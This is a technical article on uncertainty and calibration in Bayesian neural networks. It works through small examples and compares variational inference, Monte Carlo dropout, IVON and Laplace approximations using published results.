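# Uncertainty and calibration in Bayesian neural networks, including on value-laden questions

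## From fixed weights to a distribution over weights

A Bayesian neural network has a probability distribution over its weights, the adjustable numbers inside it, instead of one fixed value for each. Its prediction is an average over many settings of the weights, and the settings that fit the training data well count for more. When those settings disagree about a new input, the averaged prediction becomes less certain. Much of the interest in these networks comes from the overconfidence of ordinary ones, which often assign high probabilities to wrong answers. The review *A Primer on Bayesian Neural Networks* (Arbel, Pitas, Vladimirova and Fortuin, Statistical Science, 2026) lists this overconfidence as a reason for the Bayesian extension, along with poor interpretability and vulnerability to adversarial attacks.

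An overconfident network is not calibrated. In a calibrated network, stated probabilities match how often the answers are right, so 80% of the answers given 80% confidence are correct. For photograph labels or blood test results, anyone with the true answers can check this by counting. There is no answer key for whether it is wrong to lie to spare a friend's feelings, because the question depends on moral judgment as well as facts, and people who agree on the facts still answer differently. Before checking calibration on such a question, somebody has to decide what the stated probabilities should match.

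### What ordinary training finds

A neural network is a formula with a great many adjustable numbers in it. Each layer takes a list of numbers from the layer below, forms weighted sums of them, adds a constant to each sum and passes the results through a fixed nonlinear function. Chang (2021), in *Bayesian Neural Networks*, a short tutorial, writes a layer as

h_i = A_i(W_i h_{i−1} + b_i)

where h_{i−1} is the incoming list, W_i holds the multipliers, b_i the constants, and A_i is the nonlinear function. "The weights" usually means all the multipliers and constants of all layers together, and the single letter w stands for the whole collection. In a classifier the last layer produces one score per class, and a function called softmax turns the scores into positive numbers that add up to one.

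Training starts from random weights and changes them in small steps, each lowering a loss on a batch of examples. For a classifier, the usual loss is the negative logarithm of the probability the network assigns to the correct label. Training ends with a single setting of the weights.

Suppose such a network, with one setting of its weights, outputs 0.95 for "malignant" on a new photograph of a skin lesion. A second training run from another random start would end at other weights, might fit the training photographs just as well, and might output 0.60 for the same lesion. The 0.95 doesn't show how much the answer depends on the particular weights where training happened to stop. It does reflect a different kind of uncertainty. If 70% of the near-identical lesions in the training set were malignant, a well-fitted network outputs something near 0.7 for them. Softmax also has no output for "neither",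 so given a photograph of a teacup, the network still divides a total probability of one between benign and malignant.

### Prior, likelihood, posterior, prediction

The Bayesian treatment keeps every setting of the weights in play and gives each a probability. It needs two ingredients. The prior, p(w), is the probability distribution over the weights before any training data come in. The likelihood, p(D | w), is the probability of the observed training answers D if w were the right setting; for a classifier it is the product, over the training examples, of the probabilities that the network with weights w gives to the labels that actually occurred. Bayes' rule combines them into the posterior, the distribution over the weights once the training data are taken into account:

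p(w | D) = p(D | w) p(w) / p(D)

The denominator, called the evidence or marginal likelihood, is the integral of p(D | w) p(w) over all possible weights. Dividing by it makes the posterior integrate to one.

For a new input x, the posterior predictive averages the predictions of all settings, each in proportion to its posterior probability:

p(y | x, D) = ∫ p(y | x, w) p(w | D) dw

For example, the weights might have only two possible settings, with posterior probabilities 0.6 and 0.4. If the first setting gave the lesion a 0.99 probability of being malignant and the second gave it 0.30, the prediction would be 0.6 × 0.99 + 0.4 × 0.30, or about 0.71.

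Ordinary training fits the same scheme, since minimising the loss described above is a search for the weights with the highest likelihood. Many practitioners also penalise large weights. If the penalty is on the squared weights, training searches for the peak of the posterior under a Gaussian prior. Both approaches use a single set of weights in place of the whole distribution.

### A model with one weight

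A model small enough to solve by hand shows what the average adds. Let y = wx plus Gaussian noise of variance 0.25, let the prior on w be Gaussian with mean 0 and variance 1, and let the training data be two points, (1, 1) and (2, 2). The logarithm of the posterior is, up to a constant, the log prior plus the log likelihood:

−w²/2 − [(1 − w)² + (2 − 2w)²] / (2 × 0.25) = −w²/2 − 10(1 − w)²

Multiplying out and completing the square turns the right-hand side into −(21/2)(w − 20/21)² plus a constant. This is the logarithm of a Gaussian, so the posterior has mean 20/21, about 0.95, and variance 1/21, about 0.048. The value of w that best fits the data alone is 1, and the prior pulls the posterior mean slightly towards zero.

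A new observation at input x is wx plus fresh noise. Its predictive mean is 20x/21. Because w and the noise are independent, its predictive variance is the noise variance plus the variance of wx, or 0.25 + x²/21.

| Input x | Predictive mean | Variance from noise | Variance from the weight | Total variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.95 | 0.25 | 0.05 | 0.30 |
| 2 | 1.90 | 0.25 | 0.19 | 0.44 |
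| 10 | 9.52 | 0.25 | 4.76 | 5.01 |

At x = 1, noise makes up about five sixths of the variance. At x = 10, far outside the data, 95% of the variance comes from uncertainty about the weight, because the effect of an error in the slope grows with x. The 95% interval for a new observation at x = 10 runs from about 5.1 to 13.9. If the weight were fixed at 20/21, leaving only the noise, the interval would run from 8.5 to 10.5.

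The part of the variance that comes from the weight is epistemic uncertainty, which comes from not knowing which weights are right and can be reduced with more data. The part that comes from the noise is aleatoric uncertainty, the variation in the answer that would remain, for the given inputs and model, even if the weights were known. With ten observations at each of the two inputs instead of one, the variance from the weight at x = 10 falls from 4.76 to 0.50, while the variance from the noise stays at 0.25. For networks that output class probabilities, the corresponding split uses entropies instead of variances.

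Gillis and Trappenberg (2026), in *Uncertainty quantification for trustworthy deep learning*, call the split between the two a modelling convention and point out that the same variability may count as either kind, depending on the model class and the input features. For example, if the scatter around the line came from an unrecorded temperature, recording it would turn part of the "noise" into something the model could learn.

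### When the average is calibrated

The one-weight model also lets us compute calibration exactly. Suppose we draw a true w from the prior, generate answers at x = 1 and x = 2, compute the 95% interval at x = 10, check whether it contains a fresh observation there, and repeat this many times. The Bayesian interval contains the fresh observation in 95% of the rounds. The interval with the weight fixed at its posterior mean contains it in only about 34%. At x = 1, the fixed-weight interval still contains the observation in about 93% of the rounds. So a single setting of the weights can look well calibrated near the training data and be badly calibrated far from them.

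The 95% is guaranteed only if the imaginary experimenter draws w from the model's assumed prior and generates the data from its assumed likelihood.

A prior that is too tight can make the predictions much worse. If w has a prior variance of 0.01 instead of 1, the prior puts nearly all its probability on slopes close to zero. The posterior mean drops to 1/6, and the 95% interval at x = 10 runs from about −0.4 to 3.7. This excludes y = 10, the value on the line y = x, even though both data points lie exactly on that line. A very loose prior, with variance 100, only raises the predictive variance at x = 10 from 5.01 to 5.25. With more data, the effect of the tight prior would eventually become small too.

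A wrong likelihood is harder to notice. The posterior variance of 1/21 depends on the inputs and the assumed noise, not on the observed outputs. With data (1, 1) and (2, −2), which no straight line through the origin fits well, the posterior mean would move to −12/21, but the variance would still be 1/21. Epistemic uncertainty in a Bayesian model covers only the settings that the model contains. If the true relation bends somewhere between x = 2 and x = 10, no setting of w can represent the bend, and even the wide interval may miss the true value.

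Nobody knows the right prior for deep networks, because one weight among millions has no meaning on its own and so there is little to base a belief on. Chang describes the standard choice as an independent Gaussian with mean zero for every weight, picked mostly for mathematical convenience. He also notes that values inside the network do not stay Gaussian. Each layer multiplies random quantities by more random quantities, so the hidden units have heavier tails, meaning more frequent extremes, in deeper layers. In 2021 Chang saw no strong evidence against Gaussian priors and thought their details might matter little for prediction. Five years later, Gillis and Trappenberg still call the choice of prior under-examined. Calibration in a Bayesian network therefore has to be measured, because the theory does not guarantee it.

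### Why a deep network has no such formula

The hand calculation worked because w entered the exponent only as w and w². A Gaussian prior times such a likelihood is again a Gaussian, and the integral over it is in every textbook. One more layer is enough to break this. Replace the single weight by a product of two, so that y = uvx plus the same noise, with independent Gaussian priors of variance 1 on u and v. This is a two-layer network with one unit per layer and no nonlinear function at all. With the same two data points the log posterior is, up to a constant,

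−(u² + v²)/2 − 10(1 − uv)²

The term (uv)² is fourth order, so the posterior is no longer Gaussian. One of the two integrals in the evidence can still be solved analytically, but the other has to be computed numerically.

The posterior's shape is a bigger difficulty than its algebra. It has two peaks of equal height, one near u = v = 0.97 and one near u = v = −0.97, because flipping both signs leaves the product uv unchanged. Any path between the peaks has to cross a point where u or v is zero, and there the density is less than one eight-thousandth of its peak value. By symmetry, the posterior averages of u and v are both zero. A network built from these average weights would predict 0 for every input, while the average of the predictions follows the data closely. This is why the posterior predictive averages outputs rather than weights. A method that explores only one peak can still do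 well here because both peaks represent the same line.

Larger networks have a great many such copies. Exchanging two hidden units in a layer, along with their incoming and outgoing weights, does not change the output. A layer of 10 hidden units therefore has 3,628,800 orderings that all compute the same function. With the common ReLU unit, which passes positive values on and sets negative ones to zero, one can also double a unit's incoming weights and constant and halve its outgoing weights without changing the output, so whole curves of settings are equivalent. Because these exact copies remain however much data there is, the weights never settle on a single point, although the function they compute can. Gillis and Trappenberg's statement that with unlimited data the posterior concentrates and epistemic uncertainty vanishes needs this qualification.

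Symmetric copies don't harm prediction, since they give the same output for every input. Deep networks also have distinct solutions that fit the training data about equally well but give different answers on new inputs, like the two training runs that put the same lesion at 0.95 and 0.60. An approximation that covers only one of these solutions leaves out the disagreement that the average should reflect. In the comparison by Gillis and Trappenberg, the methods that reach several of these solutions consistently give the strongest uncertainty estimates.

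Brute force is also infeasible. Evaluating the posterior on a grid with 10 values per weight takes 10 evaluations for one weight, a million for six, and 10 to the power of one million for a million weights. *Handbook of Bayesian Deep Learning* (Agostinelli, Aitchison and colleagues, August 2026) states that none of the classical guarantees or algorithms apply unmodified to models with millions or billions of parameters. One of its ten parts covers symmetries and the fact that data cannot single out one setting of the weights.

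Researchers have worked around the missing formula from the beginning. Gillis and Trappenberg trace the Bayesian treatment of neural networks to David MacKay, who in 1992 set out a practical Bayesian framework for networks trained by backpropagation, the standard way of computing how the loss changes with each weight, and to Radford Neal, who in 1995 applied Hamiltonian Monte Carlo to them. That method draws settings of the weights from the posterior by simulating the motion of a particle over it. With a number S of such draws in hand, the integral becomes an ordinary average:

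p(y | x, D) ≈ (1/S) × [p(y | x, w₁) + … + p(y | x, w_S)]

The average is simple to compute, but it is hard to obtain draws that represent the posterior. Papamarkou, Hinkle and colleagues (2022) reported in *Challenges in Markov Chain Monte Carlo for Bayesian Neural Networks* that chains of draws in deep networks typically fail to converge to the posterior, but that draws from a chain that had not converged could still yield a valuable posterior predictive. The two-weight model suggests one way this can happen. Its two peaks give the same predictions, so a chain stuck at one of them misses half of the posterior without changing the prediction.

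## Variational inference and dropout

Variational inference fits an approximation to the posterior over weights instead of sampling from the posterior directly. The user picks a family of distributions that is easy to sample from, then uses gradient descent to search for the member closest to the posterior.

### The variational objective

Call the simple distribution q(w). The usual family gives every weight its own Gaussian, independent of all the others, so q has two adjustable numbers per weight, a mean and a standard deviation. The distance from q to the posterior is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence

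KL(q(w) || p(w | D)) = E_q[log q(w) − log p(w | D)]

where E_q means the average over weights drawn from q. The divergence is zero if the two distributions are the same and positive otherwise. Computing it directly would require the evidence p(D), the integral that nobody can solve for a deep network. Substituting Bayes' rule and rearranging gives

log p(D) − KL(q(w) || p(w | D)) = E_q[log p(D | w)] − KL(q(w) || p(w))

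The right-hand side contains only terms we can compute or estimate. It is usually called the evidence lower bound, or ELBO, because it can never exceed log p(D). The evidence is the same for every q, so the q that maximizes the ELBO is also the one closest to the posterior.

The first term on the right is the average log likelihood of the training answers under weights drawn from q. It rewards a q that sits on well-fitting weights and doesn't stray from them. The second term is a charge for moving away from the prior, and it also applies when q becomes much narrower than the prior. For the one-weight model with data (1, 1) and (2, 2), and a Gaussian q with mean m and variance s², the objective is, up to a constant,

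−10[(1 − m)² + s²] − ½(m² + s² − 1 − ln s²)

The first part alone is largest at m = 1 and s² = 0, a single best-fitting weight, as in ordinary training. The second part alone is largest at the prior. Together they are largest at m = 20/21 and s² = 1/21. This is the exact posterior, which the fit can reach because the posterior is Gaussian here.

The posterior of the two-weight network y = uvx is not an independent Gaussian. The best independent Gaussian q covers only one of the posterior's two peaks, with means of 0.95 and variances of 0.05, because a q wide enough to cover both would put much of its mass between them, where the posterior has almost none. Missing the other peak is harmless, but the fit gives the slope uv a mean of 0.90 and a variance of 0.09, while numerical integration over the exact posterior gives 0.93 and 0.05. Near a peak, a larger u must go with a smaller v to keep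 the product close to 1, and an independent q cannot represent this dependence.

### Bayes by Backprop

To maximise the objective by gradient descent, one needs the gradient of an average over random weights with respect to the parameters of their distribution. Blundell, Cornebise and colleagues (2015), in *Weight Uncertainty in Neural Networks*, got it by drawing the randomness separately from those parameters. Their algorithm, Bayes by Backprop, stores a mean μ and a number ρ for each weight, and a training step goes like this:

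1. Draw a standard Gaussian number ε for each weight.
2. Set w = μ + σε, where σ = log(1 + e^ρ) is positive whatever ρ is.
3. Run the network with these weights and compute log q(w) − log p(w) − log p(D | w), a one-sample estimate of the objective with its sign reversed.
4. Backpropagate to w as usual. Pass this gradient on to μ unchanged, and to ρ after multiplying it by ε/(1 + e^−ρ). Add the gradients that come from μ and ρ appearing in log q itself.
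5. Move μ and ρ a small step downhill.

When training uses minibatches, the loss for each one includes only a fraction of the KL term. To make a prediction, the user averages the network's outputs over several sets of weights drawn from the fitted q.

The method doubles the number of parameters, and Blundell and colleagues found that each training iteration took about twice as long as with dropout, a common training method described below. Gillis and Trappenberg also point to the extra computation at prediction time, since each sample needs its own pass through the network.

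On MNIST, a set of 70,000 images of handwritten digits, a network with two layers of 1,200 units reached a test error of 1.32%, against 1.36% for dropout and 1.88% for plain training. That result depended on a prior that mixed a wide Gaussian with a very narrow one. With an ordinary Gaussian prior, the error rose from 1.82% with 400 units per layer to 2.04% with 1,200, which was worse than plain training. Blundell and colleagues also deleted the weights whose means were smallest relative to their standard deviations. In the network they used for this test, deleting 75% of the weights left the error at 1.24% and deleting 95% raised it only to 1.29%, so most of the fitted weights contributed almost nothing to the predictions.

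### What independence does to two correlated weights

Suppose the exact posterior of two weights is Gaussian, each with variance 1, and their correlation is 0.9. The best independent Gaussian has the right means but gives each weight a variance of 1 − 0.9² = 0.19, which is the variance one weight would have if we knew the other. In a linear model, the prediction at input (1, 1) depends on the sum of the weights, and the prediction at (1, −1) depends on their difference.

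| Quantity | Exact variance | Variance in the independent fit | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sum of the weights | 3.8 | 0.38 | 0.1 |
| Difference of the weights | 0.2 | 0.38 | 1.9 |

The fit greatly understates the variance of the sum and overstates the variance of the difference. Textbooks usually warn only about the first error. Odgers, Riegler and colleagues (2026) proved in *Gaussian Mean Field Variational Inference can Overestimate Predictive Variance* that the two errors always occur together in Bayesian linear regression. Along the principal axes of the exact posterior, the ratios of fitted to exact variance average exactly 1. Here they are 0.1 for the sum and 1.9 for the difference.

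The fitted posterior overestimates variance where most predictions are likely to be made. A posterior like the one in the table arises if both weights have a prior variance of 1.9 and all the training inputs lie on the line through (1, −1). The data greatly reduce uncertainty about the difference between the weights but leave their sum as uncertain as before. Predictions for new inputs like the training inputs depend only on the difference, whose fitted variance is nearly twice the true one. Odgers and colleagues' main theorem shows more generally that, if every weight has the same prior variance, the fitted variance averaged over the training inputs is never below the exact one.

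The error grows with the number of weights. If there are 1,024 weights, the data still inform only one direction, and the exact variance is still 0.1 in that direction and 1.9 in every other, then the independent fit has a variance of 1.87 in every direction. The data have cut the exact variance in the informed direction by a factor of 19, but the fit reflects almost none of that reduction. A user could shrink the fitted variances by hand until they match near the training data, but the fit would then be even more overconfident elsewhere. On regression data with 500 fixed basis functions, Odgers and colleagues found that best matching the exact predictions required shrinking the fitted variances for familiar inputs and often widening them for unfamiliar ones.

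### Wide networks that fall back to the prior

In linear regression the independent fit at least gets the mean right, but with a hidden layer it can get the mean wrong too. The independence assumption is usually called *mean-field*. *Wide Mean-Field Bayesian Neural Networks Ignore the Data* (2022) proves that, with the training data held fixed, the predictions of the best mean-field Gaussian approach those of the prior as the layers get wider. The theorem covers activation functions that are symmetric about the origin, such as tanh, but not ReLU.

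Zhang and Randrianarisoa (2026), in *The Impact of Likelihood Tempering on the Limiting Predictive Moments*, studied a case simple enough to work through by hand, a linear network with one hidden layer of M units. The prior variance of the outgoing weights is 1/M, which keeps the prior over functions stable as M grows. The prior means of the weights are zero, so the network can predict a nonzero slope only if the weight means of at least one unit move away from zero. The KL penalty for a given slope grows with √M, but the improvement in fit stays the same. At the optimum, at most one unit has nonzero means, and beyond a certain width none does.

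For the data points (1, 1) and (2, 2), with noise variance 0.25 and prior variance 1 for the incoming weights, their equations give a predicted slope of (19 − √M)/20 for M units. This is 0.90 for one unit, as in the two-weight network above, 0.45 for a hundred, and zero for 361 or more. The exact posterior mean of the slope changes little, from 0.93 with one unit to 0.95 in the limit of infinite width. With more data, the predicted slope reaches zero at a larger width, which is 39,601 units for ten observations at each input instead of one.

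A common fix is to multiply the KL term by a factor T below 1. Zhang and Randrianarisoa found that as the network size M grows, T has to fall like 1/√M to recover the exact mean and like 1/M to recover the exact variance, so no schedule of the form τ/M^c can do both. They checked this in a simulation with 40 data points, where the exact mean and variance at a test input were 1.03 and 0.25. The schedule set for the mean left the variance near its prior value of 0.5. The schedule set for the variance moved the mean to 2.05, the value least squares gives without any prior.

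### Monte Carlo dropout

Dropout is a training method that aims to reduce overfitting by setting a random selection of units to zero in each training pass, so the network can't rely on any one of them. Users normally switch it off for prediction. *Dropout as a Bayesian Approximation* (Gal and Ghahramani, 2015) proposed leaving it on, running the same input through the network many times and averaging the outputs. The spread of the outputs serves as a measure of epistemic uncertainty, and in regression one adds a constant for noise in the data.

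The justification comes from variational inference. Dropping a unit is equivalent to setting all its outgoing weights to zero, so a network with dropout draws its weights from a distribution q in which each unit's outgoing weights are either at their trained values or all zero. Gal and Ghahramani showed that dropout training with a penalty on squared weights approximately minimises the KL divergence from this q to the posterior of a deep Gaussian process, a model that defines a probability distribution directly over functions and is closely related to a Bayesian neural network. Unlike Bayes by Backprop, the method adds no parameters and works on networks already trained with dropout. This has made it popular, and researchers have applied it to language models answering moral dilemmas.

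Gal and Ghahramani compared dropout with an older variational method and with probabilistic backpropagation, another approximate Bayesian method, on ten regression data sets. Dropout gave the observed answers a higher average log probability on all ten. On Boston house prices, for example, it scored −2.46, against −2.57 for probabilistic backpropagation and −2.90 for the variational method. They also tested a digit classifier on a gradually rotated image of a 1. The classifier labeled some of the rotated images as a 5, but the probability it gave that class varied across nearly the whole range from 0 to 1 over 100 passes, a sign that the label was unreliable.

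The main objection is that this spread need not shrink as data accumulate. *On the Expressiveness of Approximate Inference in Bayesian Neural Networks* (Foong, Burt and colleagues, 2019) traces the objection to Osband and colleagues, who pointed out in 2018 that duplicating the data leaves the dropout predictions unchanged and that in linear models the uncertainty does not fall with more data, provided the dropout rate and the weight penalty stay fixed. The one-weight model shows why. Suppose the weight is dropped with probability 0.1 and the model is trained without a penalty on points on the line y = x. The passes that drop the weight predict zero whatever its value, so only the other passes influence training, which settles on w = 1 however many points there are. At x = 10 the network then outputs 10 with probability 0.9 and 0 with probability 0.1, a variance of 9. This variance is the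 same with two observations as with twenty, whereas the exact posterior variance at x = 10 falls from 4.76 to 0.50.

Foong and colleagues add in a footnote that a fixed prior requires the weight penalty to shrink as the data set grows, but that would not help in this example, which has no penalty. Larger networks can partly compensate. In one of Gal and Ghahramani's experiments, networks with dropout rates of 0.1 and 0.2 started with different amounts of uncertainty and ended with almost the same amount. This makes the choice of rate look less important, but the experiment doesn't test whether uncertainty falls with more data.

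Defenders of the method reply that the rate can be learned. Gal and Ghahramani's derivation includes the dropout probabilities among the parameters of q, so in principle training can adjust them along with the weights. More data gives the likelihood term more influence, which lowers the rate because random zeros worsen the fit. I see no flaw in this reply, but it only helps people who learn the rate.

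 Gal and Ghahramani set theirs by hand, at 0.05 or 0.005 for the regression data and 0.5 for the digits.

### Uncertainty between clusters of data

When the training inputs form two separate clusters, a good method should be confident at both and less confident between them. Foong and colleagues proved that dropout can't do this at any dropout rate in a network with one hidden layer of ReLU units, if the inputs themselves aren't dropped. On the line between two inputs, the variance never exceeds the larger of the variances at the two ends. With independent Gaussians over the weights instead of dropout, the variance at a point between two inputs is at most the sum of the variances at the ends, provided the line passes through the origin and the point is closer to the origin than both inputs.

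Independence of the output weights is again the cause. The variance of the output is then a plain sum over hidden units, and each unit contributes the variance of its output weight times its squared activation. A squared ReLU activation curves upwards everywhere, and so does any sum of them, so the total can't bulge in the middle. With correlated weights, the contributions could cancel at the clusters without cancelling between them. (For Gaussians the first-layer weights vary too, which adds a second term with a similar restriction.)

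Foong and colleagues fitted a network with 50 hidden units to two clusters of data, using Hamiltonian Monte Carlo as the reference for the exact posterior. They also computed the exact answer for an infinitely wide network. The two results agreed closely, and both showed much more uncertainty between the clusters than at them. The mean-field Gaussian and dropout approximations showed as little uncertainty between the clusters as at them.

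With two or more hidden layers, the theorems no longer apply. Both families can represent any continuous mean together with any continuous variance, but training does not find these solutions. In deeper networks, the two methods were still often overconfident by a factor of ten between the clusters and somewhat underconfident at the clusters. This fits the pattern that Odgers and colleagues later proved for linear regression. When Foong and colleagues started training from a q that already had the right shape, maximising the ELBO removed the bulge, so the objective is at least partly responsible.

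They also tested how this affects a practical task, choosing which data to label. The data set had 11,934 measurements from a ship's propulsion system. Each method started with five labelled points and added 50 more, one at a time, always choosing the point it was most uncertain about. The errors below are for networks with one hidden layer, on a scale where always predicting the average gives an error of about 1.

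| Method | Error, most uncertain points | Error, random points |
|---|---|---|
| Exact inference, infinitely wide network | 0.04 | 0.12 |
| Mean-field Gaussian | 0.94 | 0.15 |
| Monte Carlo dropout | 0.69 | 0.22 |

Choosing points by their approximate uncertainties worked much worse than choosing at random. The mean-field method selected no points from many of the clusters, including all those nearest the centre of the data. Dropout kept sampling clusters it had already sampled heavily because its uncertainty there did not fall, the behaviour Osband and colleagues had objected to. With four hidden layers, both methods did about as well as random choice.

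*'In-Between' Uncertainty in Bayesian Neural Networks* (2019) reports that the standard train-test splits of the UCI collection, a public archive of mostly small data sets, do not adequately test uncertainty between clusters of data. Gal and Ghahramani's favourable regression results come from random splits of such data sets, in which most test points lie close to training points.

### Variational training at scale

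For years variational training also lagged behind ordinary training in accuracy on large networks. Shen, Daheim and colleagues (2024), in *Variational Learning is Effective for Large Deep Networks*, reported that an optimiser called IVON (Improved Variational Online Newton) closes the gap. It fits a mean-field Gaussian, like Bayes by Backprop, but doesn't treat the standard deviations as extra parameters for ordinary gradient descent. For each weight it keeps a running estimate h of the curvature of the loss, and sets

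σ = 1/√(N(h + δ))

where N is the number of training examples and δ is the strength of the weight penalty, which plays the role of the prior. If the loss rises steeply when a weight changes, the weight gets a narrow distribution. IVON estimates the curvature by multiplying the gradient at a sampled w by (w − μ)/σ², so a step needs no second backward pass and costs nearly the same as one of Adam, the standard optimiser for large networks.

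Shen and colleagues trained language models of the GPT-2 design from scratch on 49.2 billion tokens. They measured perplexity, the exponential of the average negative log probability per token, where lower is better. IVON reached lower perplexity than AdamW, a common variant of Adam, at all three model sizes: 12.6 versus 13.0 with 773 million parameters, 14.1 versus 14.5 with 355 million, and 17.9 versus 18.1 with 125 million. Averaging predictions over draws of the weights lowered perplexity further, but only with more than eight draws.

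For images they also reported expected calibration error (ECE), the average gap between confidence and accuracy over groups of predictions with similar confidence. On ImageNet, which has 1,000 classes, a network of 26 million parameters had an accuracy of 77.5% and an ECE of 0.022 with IVON, 76.6% and 0.038 with stochastic gradient descent (SGD), and 75.2% and 0.066 with AdamW. When IVON used just the mean weights, its ECE was 0.035, only slightly better than SGD's. Most of its calibration advantage over SGD therefore came from averaging predictions over 64 draws of the weights, which takes 64 passes through the network per prediction.

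A comparison on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, includes the other methods in this section. NLL is the average negative log probability of the correct label. A deep ensemble averages the predictions of several networks, here five, trained separately from different random starts.

| Method | Accuracy | NLL | ECE |
|---|---|---|---|
| SGD | 91.9% | 0.288 | 0.040 |
| Bayes by Backprop | 91.1% | 0.289 | 0.053 |
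| Monte Carlo dropout | 91.9% | 0.242 | 0.008 |
| IVON | 92.7% | 0.219 | 0.008 |
| Deep ensemble | 93.6% | 0.198 | 0.014 |
| Five IVON runs combined | 94.4% | 0.179 | 0.029 |

Bayes by Backprop was less accurate and worse calibrated than plain SGD. Dropout matched IVON on calibration error despite its theoretical weaknesses, but these test images resemble the training images, and the theorems about gaps between clusters have little bearing on that case. Combining five IVON runs gave the best accuracy and NLL but a worse ECE than a single run.

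IVON's results may not conflict with the theorem that wide mean-field networks ignore their data, because the theorem holds the data fixed while the width grows. In the linear example, ten times the data allowed about a hundred times as many units, so networks trained on a million photographs or billions of tokens may be far from the collapse. The effect does seem to appear when there are few data. Odgers and colleagues used IVON to fit two networks to points on a sine curve, one with 16 units per layer and one with 512. Both fitted the curve reasonably well, but the larger network was considerably less certain in the region where it had data. They present this as preliminary evidence.

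Shen and colleagues report that IVON works poorly with batch normalisation, a standard component of image networks, and that sampling weights adds overhead they expect to be hard to remove. Some later methods, such as VIKING (2025), drop the independence assumption, and Odgers and colleagues suspect that these methods succeed partly because they avoid inflated variance near the data. Others, variational adapters such as BLoB, keep a simple q but apply it only to a small set of weights added to a large language model.

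## The Laplace approximation around a trained network

Variational methods fit a distribution over the weights during training. The Laplace approximation, which MacKay brought to neural networks, starts from a network that somebody has already trained in the ordinary way, and builds a Gaussian around its weights. The recipe has three steps:

1. Train with a penalty on squared weights, so that training ends near a peak ŵ of the posterior.
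2. Measure how sharply the loss, summed over the training examples, curves around ŵ. The result is a matrix H of second derivatives, with one row and one column per weight.
3. Take the Gaussian with mean ŵ and covariance (H + αI)⁻¹, where α is the precision of the prior (one over its variance) and I is the identity matrix.

The approximate posterior is narrow in directions where small changes to the weights quickly worsen the fit. If the data don't constrain a direction, the curvature of the loss there is zero and the variance stays at 1/α, its value under the prior. In the one-weight model, the loss has curvature 20 and the prior has precision 1, so the approximation gives a variance of 1/21, which is the exact posterior variance.

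Training a deep network rarely stops exactly at a peak, so H can have negative curvature in some directions, and then no valid Gaussian exists. Most users therefore replace H with the generalised Gauss–Newton matrix, the sum over training examples of JᵀΛJ, where J holds the derivatives of the network's outputs with respect to the weights and Λ is the curvature of the loss with respect to those outputs. The Gauss–Newton matrix never has negative curvature. In a two-class classifier Λ equals p(1 − p), which is 0.25 for a training example with predicted probability 0.5 and about 0.01 at 0.99. Examples the network already fits with high confidence therefore do little to narrow the Gaussian.

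### Making the matrix affordable

The image network in *Reparameterization invariance in approximate Bayesian inference* (Roy, Miani and colleagues, 2024) has 270,000 weights, which is small by current standards, but its full curvature matrix has about 73 billion entries. There are three common ways to shrink the problem.

The crudest is to keep only the diagonal, one number per weight, which discards all correlations between weights.

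Kronecker factoring keeps correlations between weights in the same layer. The gradient for a single weight is the incoming activation times the backpropagated error signal, so one training example's curvature matrix for the layer factors exactly into one matrix for the activations and one for the error signals. The approximation averages each matrix separately over the training set and then multiplies the averages, as if activations and error signals were unrelated. For a layer with 1,000 inputs and 1,000 outputs, this requires storing two million numbers instead of a trillion.

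The third option treats only the last layer as uncertain and keeps the earlier layers fixed. The scores are linear in the last layer's weights, so the problem becomes an ordinary Bayesian regression on the features the network has learned. This option leaves out uncertainty about the features. Gillis and Trappenberg nevertheless consider the last-layer versions the most practical. Restricting the Gaussian to a few weights also makes the Laplace approximation feasible for the adapters of large language models.

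### Why the network is usually linearised first

With the Gaussian in hand, the obvious next step is to average the network's outputs over draws of the weights, as in variational inference. This "sampled Laplace" often works badly. Most users instead replace the network by its tangent at the trained weights,

f_lin(w, x) = f(ŵ, x) + J(x)(w − ŵ)

and average the predictions of this linear model. It seems odd that a second approximation should improve on the first, but the two-weight network y = uvx shows how it can.

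One of its peaks is at u = v = 0.97, where the Gauss–Newton matrix plus the prior precision has diagonal entries of 20 and off-diagonal entries of 19. The resulting Gaussian has a variance of 1/39 in the direction where u and v rise together, and a variance of 1 in the direction where one rises as the other falls. Small moves in the second direction leave the product uv almost unchanged, so the data don't restrict them and the variance comes entirely from the prior.

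| Method | Mean of the slope uv | Variance of the slope |
|---|---|---|
| Exact posterior | 0.93 | 0.05 |
| Laplace, linearised | 0.95 | 0.05 |
| Laplace, sampled weights | 0.46 | 0.55 |

But a step of typical length in the second direction isn't small. It gives u = 1.68 and v = 0.27, whose product is 0.45, and the opposite step gives the same product. Nearly all the draws therefore flatten the line, and their average misses even the training points. This is the underfitting that papers report for sampled Laplace. Steps in the second direction do not change the tangent model's slope. Using the true second derivatives instead of the Gauss–Newton matrix reduces the underfitting in this example, with a mean of 0.71 and a variance of 0.18, but does not remove it.

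Immer and colleagues proposed the linearised prediction in 2021 on grounds of consistency. The Gauss–Newton matrix is the exact curvature of the tangent model, so predictions should come from that model too. This is a good reason to linearise, but it doesn't show what goes wrong if we don't.

### From score to probability

For a classifier with two classes, the linearised network's score at a new input is Gaussian. Its mean m is the trained network's own score, and its variance is s² = J(x)ΣJ(x)ᵀ, where Σ is the covariance of the weights. The probability of the first class is the average of the sigmoid function, 1/(1 + e^−a), over scores a drawn from this Gaussian. That average has no exact formula, but a close approximation is

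p ≈ sigmoid(m / √(1 + πs²/8))

It comes from replacing the sigmoid with the cumulative distribution function of a Gaussian, which has almost the same shape and can be averaged exactly. The factor π/8 makes the slopes of the two curves match at zero.

With a score of 4 and no variance, the probability is 0.98. With a variance of 10, the square root is 2.22, so the effective score falls to 1.80 and the probability to 0.86. Numerical integration gives 0.865. With a variance of 100, the probability falls to 0.65.

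Dividing the score by a number above 1 moves the probability towards 0.5 but never past it, so in two-class problems linearised Laplace can't correct a wrong label. It can only lower the network's confidence in that label, which improves calibration if the network was overconfident and worsens it if the network was underconfident. The size of the reduction depends heavily on α. A small α means a wide prior and large variances, so setting α too low can make an overconfident network underconfident.

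### Different weights, same function

Another defect of sampled Laplace is that it can give different uncertainties for weights that compute the same function. Doubling u and halving v leaves the two-weight network's line unchanged, but sampling from a Gaussian built at the new weights gives a slope with mean 0.72 and variance 0.17, compared with 0.46 and 0.55 at the original weights. The prior density is higher at the balanced pair, but an optimiser that stops early could end at either. With linearisation, the variance is 0.049 at both.

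This defect involves two different settings of the weights, in the same coordinates, that compute the same function. Whether results stay the same under a change of coordinates, which gives every setting of the weights a new label, is a separate question. *The Geometry of Neural Nets' Parameter Spaces Under Reparametrization* (2023) argues that the Laplace estimate of the evidence p(D), which people use to compare models, does stay the same under such a change.

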